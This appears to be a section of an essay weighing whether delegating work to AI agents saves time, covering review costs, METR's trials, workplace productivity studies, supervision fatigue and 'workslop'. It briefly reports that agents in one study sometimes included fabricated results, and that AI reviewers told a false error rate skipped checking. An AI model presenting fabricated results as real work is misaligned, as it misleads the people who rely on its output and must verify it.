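The easiest way to make delegation appear to save more time is to review less. Suppose the 20-minute review catches every unusable result and a five-minute review catches a third of them. In the 30% case, the shorter review cuts the average time from 53 minutes to 26, partly because the user now redoes only one job in ten. The apparent saving grows from seven minutes to 34, but one job in five goes out with an error the user missed. If each of those errors later takes up more than 135 minutes of someone's time, the full review would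 have taken less time overall. Above 170 minutes, so would doing the job by hand.

Lijo calls this kind of threshold the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per job divided by the extra errors per job. He calculates it for an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. The AI was therefore worth using only if finding and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

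Lijo also tested how misplaced trust affects checking, using AI reviewers in place of people. Of the financial briefs they reviewed, 30% had a wrong figure. When he told the reviewers the true rate, they let no errors through. When he told them it was 3%, 29 of 40 checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewers were following costs written into their prompt, so this is weak evidence about people, though a user who overrates an agent has the same reason to skip the check.

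Sometimes it is right to skip checking an agent's work. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, reports that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing each other's code. It argues for handing this work to agents and claims that mandatory human review is no longer worthwhile for routine changes. That could well be true where errors are rare and do little harm, but someone has to establish that they are rare. Lijo calculates that a user who wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of results are faulty has to check about 300 in a row and find nothing wrong.

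### METR's trials

People are also poor at judging from memory how much time delegation saved. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial they ran for METR. In it, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI tools, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

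Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey, but the sample was small and unusual. These developers knew their projects so well that they could work quickly by hand, which left an assistant little time to save. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Lijo's re-analysis shows that the size of the slowdown depends on the choice of average, since the 19% describes a typical task while total hours rose by about 24%. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

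The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools date from early 2025. But developers' beliefs about their speed were off by about 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to distrust impressions.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. As METR (2026) reported in February, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable, for several reasons:

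- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand.
- Some participants left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI.
- People who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting, couldn't say how long each task had taken.

The first two problems probably removed the people and tasks that gained most, so METR thinks the true speedup was larger. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged some developers from taking part.

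METR has since tried less labor-intensive methods. In one, METR (2026) had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. By its estimates, the staff were between 1.5 and 13 times faster on the work they did with Claude Code. METR treats this as a rough upper limit, partly because the model's estimates tended to be too high. People also don't use agents all day. Someone who is four times faster for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times faster overall.

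The estimate is also too high because agents lead people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In a check of one employee's changes, such work made up about 47% of the time the changes were estimated to take by hand. If the treasurer spends an hour with an agent on a dashboard that would have taken six hours by hand, the agent has saved five hours only if the treasurer would have built the dashboard anyway. Otherwise the dashboard has added an hour of work, though it may still be worth that hour.

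METR (2026) found the same difference when it surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work was. The median answer was three times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

### What other studies counted

AI can save a great deal of time on work that suits it. Lijo collects several published results that report both time and quality.

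| Who used AI | Effect on time | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers on one well-defined task | 56% less | No significant difference |
| People doing writing tasks | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consultants on tasks that suited GPT-4 | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| Less-skilled customer support staff | 30% more cases resolved per hour | Better |
| The most skilled support staff | Little or no gain | Slightly worse |
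| Physicians | About two minutes more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |

These people used assistants to help with their work, but handing over a whole job can turn out differently. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares people and agents on 16 realistic tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. People who fitted AI into their usual way of working were 24.3% more efficient. People who had it automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time verifying and debugging. The agents alone were at least 88% faster than people, but their work was worse and sometimes included fabricated results.

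Studies of companies rarely count the time spent on review. Many count merged changes, which are code changes that someone has accepted into a project. Anthropic used this measure when it credited its automatic checker with a 25% rise. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used an unplanned experiment to test whether a better model leads to more merges. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 of them. The share of their changes merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

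The better model may still have saved time. More than 90% of these developers' changes were merged anyway, so the merge rate had little room to improve. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied, and doesn't show how many hours the work took.

What happens after a merge is more informative. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that developers later reversed 6.1% of the changes written by Codex, about half the rate for changes written by people. The agents may have received easier jobs, and the data end in July 2025, but the result contradicts the idea that agents' work always needs more repair than people's. Repair work can also come before the merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research in which projects accepted most of Claude Code's changes,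 but nearly half only after a person had revised them.

Surveys and company data mostly link AI use to higher output but also more problems. DORA (2025), Google's research programme on software delivery, found that teams that adopted AI delivered more software, but less stably. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post on DORA's 2026 report, reports that incidents rose 242% per proposed change and nearly 60% per month. Both figures can be true of the same teams only if those teams proposed about half as many changes as before, so the larger figure should be treated with caution. BlueOptima's *Gen AI License-based Usage Impact on Software Development Productivity* (2026) compared 12,744 developers who had AI licences with 8,929 who didn't. Those with licences produced 4.74% more, but their code quality deteriorated at twice the rate. BlueOptima sells software that measures developers,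 and its data end in September 2025.

Averages also hide large differences between companies. In McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot*, 25% of senior product and engineering leaders said that more than a quarter of their teams had at least doubled their productivity. But 30% reported a reduction, according to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026). These figures are leaders' impressions and may be inaccurate, since the developers in METR's trial misjudged even their own work.

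The best office evidence comes from an experiment with 6,000 workers, half of whom received an AI tool in their email, document and meeting software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports that workers who used the tool spent three fewer hours a week on email. The average saving among everyone with access was 1.4 hours a week. The experiment did not measure the quality of the emails, and the tool was an assistant rather than an agent.

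People may spend much of the time they save correcting the AI's work. In a Workday survey of 3,200 business leaders, 85% of employees saved between one and seven hours a week, but nearly 40% of that time went on rework, according to The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week*. Someone who saves five hours would keep about three. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* cites a February 2026 study in which 80% of companies that used AI reported no effect on productivity.

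### The effort of supervising

Adding up the time counts every minute equally, but an hour of reviewing can be more tiring than an hour of doing the work. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported a lighter workload but still found supervision mentally demanding.

In March 2026, the *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies, summarised in BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. It affected 14% of the workers who used AI, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

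Werner reports in *AI Overuse Can Cause Cognitive Fatigue in Workers* that people whose AI tools needed close oversight put in 14% more mental effort and felt 12% more fatigue. Workers with "brain fry" made 39% more major errors. They were also more likely to want to leave their jobs (34% versus 25%), according to *AI Brain Fry*, an interview with Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, who worked on the study.

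A single survey can't show that AI caused the fatigue. Overloaded people may use AI more often and also make more mistakes, and workers reported their own errors. The study also found that burnout scores were lower when AI replaced routine tasks, though mental fatigue was not lower, according to a post also titled *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*.

Fatigue can cancel a small saving. If a tired user needs 30 minutes for the review in the first example instead of 20, the delegated job takes 63 minutes on average, which is longer than doing it by hand. A tired user who stops after 20 minutes will probably miss more errors.

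### Work passed on to colleagues

A user can overestimate the time saved by leaving out the time other people spend on review. If the sales manager saves 40 minutes on a customer summary but three colleagues each spend 20 minutes working out why a figure is wrong, the company has lost 20 minutes.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August. They asked how reviewing code had changed since coworkers began writing it with AI.

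| Reviewers' experience since AI-assisted coding | Agreed, or said more often | Disagreed, or said less often |
|---|---|---|
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Reviewing is mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| The author can't explain the change | 49% | 26% |
| The review is less thorough than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacks necessary context | 20% | 47% |

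One developer complained that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". But descriptions gave more of the context that reviewers needed, and authors left comments unaddressed less often than before. Most respondents who used AI for their own reviews also thought it made those reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up, though they may have turned to AI because they were already overloaded. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and reviewers with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

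*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in a sample of public projects, the share of agents' changes merged with no visible review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for changes by people. The added review is good for quality, but it shifts time spent on the work from the person who delegated it to the person who checks it.

The office equivalent is called "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. In a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, 40% had received some in the past month, according to Fortune (2025). Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, 18% came from people who reported to the respondent, and 16% from managers. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admit to sending it at least sometimes.

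Recipients spent almost two hours on each case, and BetterUp puts the cost to a company of 10,000 people at $9 million a year. However, AB magazine quotes one of the researchers as saying that recipients spent only about 20 minutes more than they would have if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $9 million counts the full two hours, as seems likely, the extra cost is closer to $1.5 million. Even so, a colleague who loses 20 minutes loses more than the seven minutes saved in the first example.

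### Keeping a record

A user who wants to know whether delegation saves time can keep a log. Before each job, they estimate how long it would take by hand and note whether they would do it at all without the agent. Afterwards, they record the minutes they spent briefing and supervising the agent and reviewing and fixing its work, including on runs they abandoned. A month later, they ask the recipients whether they had to fix anything.

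The least reliable figure in the comparison is the user's estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand, as METR's developers showed. For recurring jobs, such as a weekly report, the user can toss a coin to decide whether to delegate each one, and time the work either way. This method will reveal only large differences. Lijo calculates that METR's trial, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. A user who times twenty reports might detect that an agent cuts an hour's work to 15 minutes, but not that it cuts it to 53. If the difference is that small, the user can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as which way of working is less tiring or which leaves them better able to explain the report.
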